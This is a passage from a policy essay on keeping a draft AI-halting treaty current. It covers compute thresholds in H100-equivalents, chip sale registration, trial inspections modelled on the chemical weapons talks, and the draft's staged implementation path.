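Newer hardware also changes who falls under the limit. When the draft was written, its limit of 16 H100s equaled two standard servers. One NVIDIA B200 chip is about as fast as 2.3 H100s, so a single standard server with eight B200s now equals about 18 H100s. A university that buys one would have to move it to a declared facility. The limit is now too loose to stop secret training, yet it also covers small owners, and no single new number would fix both problems.

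That is a reason to prepare several wordings in advance:

| Wording | What it would achieve | Main drawback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 16 H100-equivalents or 1,280 gigabytes | Leaves owners of a single H100 server alone | Gives less protection every year |
| 8 H100-equivalents or 640 gigabytes | Covers every standard H100 server | Adds many small owners and makes up for less than eight months of progress |
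| The first wording, plus registration of every sale above one H100-equivalent | Helps to catch people who build clusters from single chips | Needs a large register and misses chips sold earlier |

Scher and colleagues considered registering sales but left it out because they don't expect many loose chips to remain once authorities have catalogued the clusters, and they hope whistleblowers will report new ones. Leaving it out was reasonable when a useful secret run needed 16 chips for two years. It is less reasonable if the same chips can do the work in a few months, which makes the third wording the best of these for a draft in late 2026.

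Two or three editors could review every number in the draft twice a year and after any big change in training methods. Ideally, they would include a Chinese lawyer and an engineer who has run a data centre. They should publish a list of changes with each version, keep the old versions available, and correct the companion treaty at the same time. If a number's review is late, the draft should say so beside the number, because an official in a hurry may otherwise copy it.

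### Finding gaps by trying things out

Some faults in a draft appear only when people try to follow it. During the chemical weapons talks, governments ran trial inspections at their own chemical plants from the late 1980s and reported the results to the other negotiators. Britain also practised challenge inspections at its own military sites. These trials helped develop "managed access", in which the hosts may cover sensitive equipment or limit where inspectors go but must find another way to answer the inspectors' questions. The finished convention has detailed rules for managed access.

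The easiest way to test an AI draft would be for two engineers to independently classify the same 20 machines under Article II and Article V, using only data sheets, and then compare their answers. They would disagree about the ten H200s.

A trial search would cost more. A university could let one team hide several eight-chip and 16-chip clusters on its campus while another team looked for them using purchase records, electricity use and interviews. If the searchers found nearly all the larger clusters and few of the smaller ones, negotiators would have a much better reason to keep the limit at 16 than they have now. The trial would still make clusters seem easier to find than they would be in a rival state, because a university would share its records more readily.

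Scher and colleagues' current recommendations for early action include funding pilot verification efforts that use satellite data or other open sources. These pilots could test the larger limits in the appendix on finding chips, but satellites wouldn't help much in finding 16 processors in a cupboard.

Institutions need a different kind of exercise. Former officials could play the United States, China, the Netherlands and a country with no AI industry, and try to use the agreement during a dispute about a hidden data centre. They would probably discover within an hour that the accused country has a veto. The organisers should record which article failed and what the players did instead, so that an editor knows what to correct.

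### Using parts of the agreement early

Governments could also test some clauses on themselves before they accept any limits. Appendix C of the MIRI draft sets out six stages, beginning with early talks between the United States and China. The first three move from a joint declaration to exchanges of information, and then to negotiated limits and trial checks on chip use. The full agreement takes effect in the fourth stage. In the fifth, researchers work on alignment, misuse, unemployment and concentration of power, and in the sixth, the world builds superintelligence safely.

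The second stage is the most useful for maintaining a draft, because the two governments would exchange confidential annual reports on their most consequential AI systems. The reports would cover each system's purpose, capabilities and hardware, and the locations and capacities of data centres, but not the models' parameters or algorithms. Other countries could then use the same format. If the two governments based that format on the chip register in Article V, they would learn which definitions cause problems before mistakes had legal consequences.

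They could start with clusters far larger than 16 H100-equivalents, perhaps those above 10,000, and lower the threshold as their inspectors gained experience. In the third stage, they could phase in inspections the same way.

The path has no dates, though, and no conditions for moving from one stage to the next. If the first three stages took a year each, a FLOP limit written at the start would probably be far too loose by the time it became law. Governments would have to update the limits at every stage, even before the limits are binding.

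The drafters are also less committed to this path than its place in the report suggests. The paper presents the agreement as a way to act today, but the current version of Appendix C adds that it is "a hypothetical scenario rather than a recommendation". In a footnote to the companion treaty, its drafters write that they don't recommend starting with smaller steps, because they think the situation is already out of hand and may not become much clearer before it is too late.

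The worry about small steps is reasonable if they replace a halt. It is a weaker objection to exchanging data or running trial inspections, because the full agreement would need both anyway. Two governments could announce a register, call it progress and stop there, so a joint declaration should include a date for the next stage.

### If negotiators rewrite everything

All this maintenance could be wasted. Governments like to write their own treaties, and they may ignore a text by campaigners, especially one that begins by predicting human extinction. For example, the negotiators of the 2017 nuclear ban had a detailed model treaty, developed over twenty years, but chose a short treaty with a different approach to verification.

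The Chemical Weapons Convention is a much better case for careful drafting, but governments were responsible for that text from the beginning, and their diplomats had reasons to keep it because they had argued over each clause. Outsiders can't get the same result by publishing new versions on a website. They need at least one government to adopt their draft as a working paper, as Costa Rica did, and preferably one that will take part in the negotiations from the start.

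The cases also suggest that tested procedures last better than text drafted by outsiders. The practice inspections of the 1980s helped to shape rules that are still in force, while most of the nuclear model's verification articles were left out of the 2017 treaty. Three cases are too few to prove this, and the nuclear powers' absence from the 2017 talks explains much of that treaty's brevity. Still, drafters with limited money should probably spend it on measuring progress and trying out searches before they polish the articles again.

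Scher and colleagues call their numbers guesses and accept that the parties would have to negotiate the agreement themselves, with experts reviewing the text. But they wrote the draft for leaders who may be in a hurry. The chemical weapons negotiators had eight years to find mistakes in their rolling text. Governments trying to stop a dangerous AI project within a few months would have much less time to make changes, and would be more likely to sign the draft's numbers unchanged.
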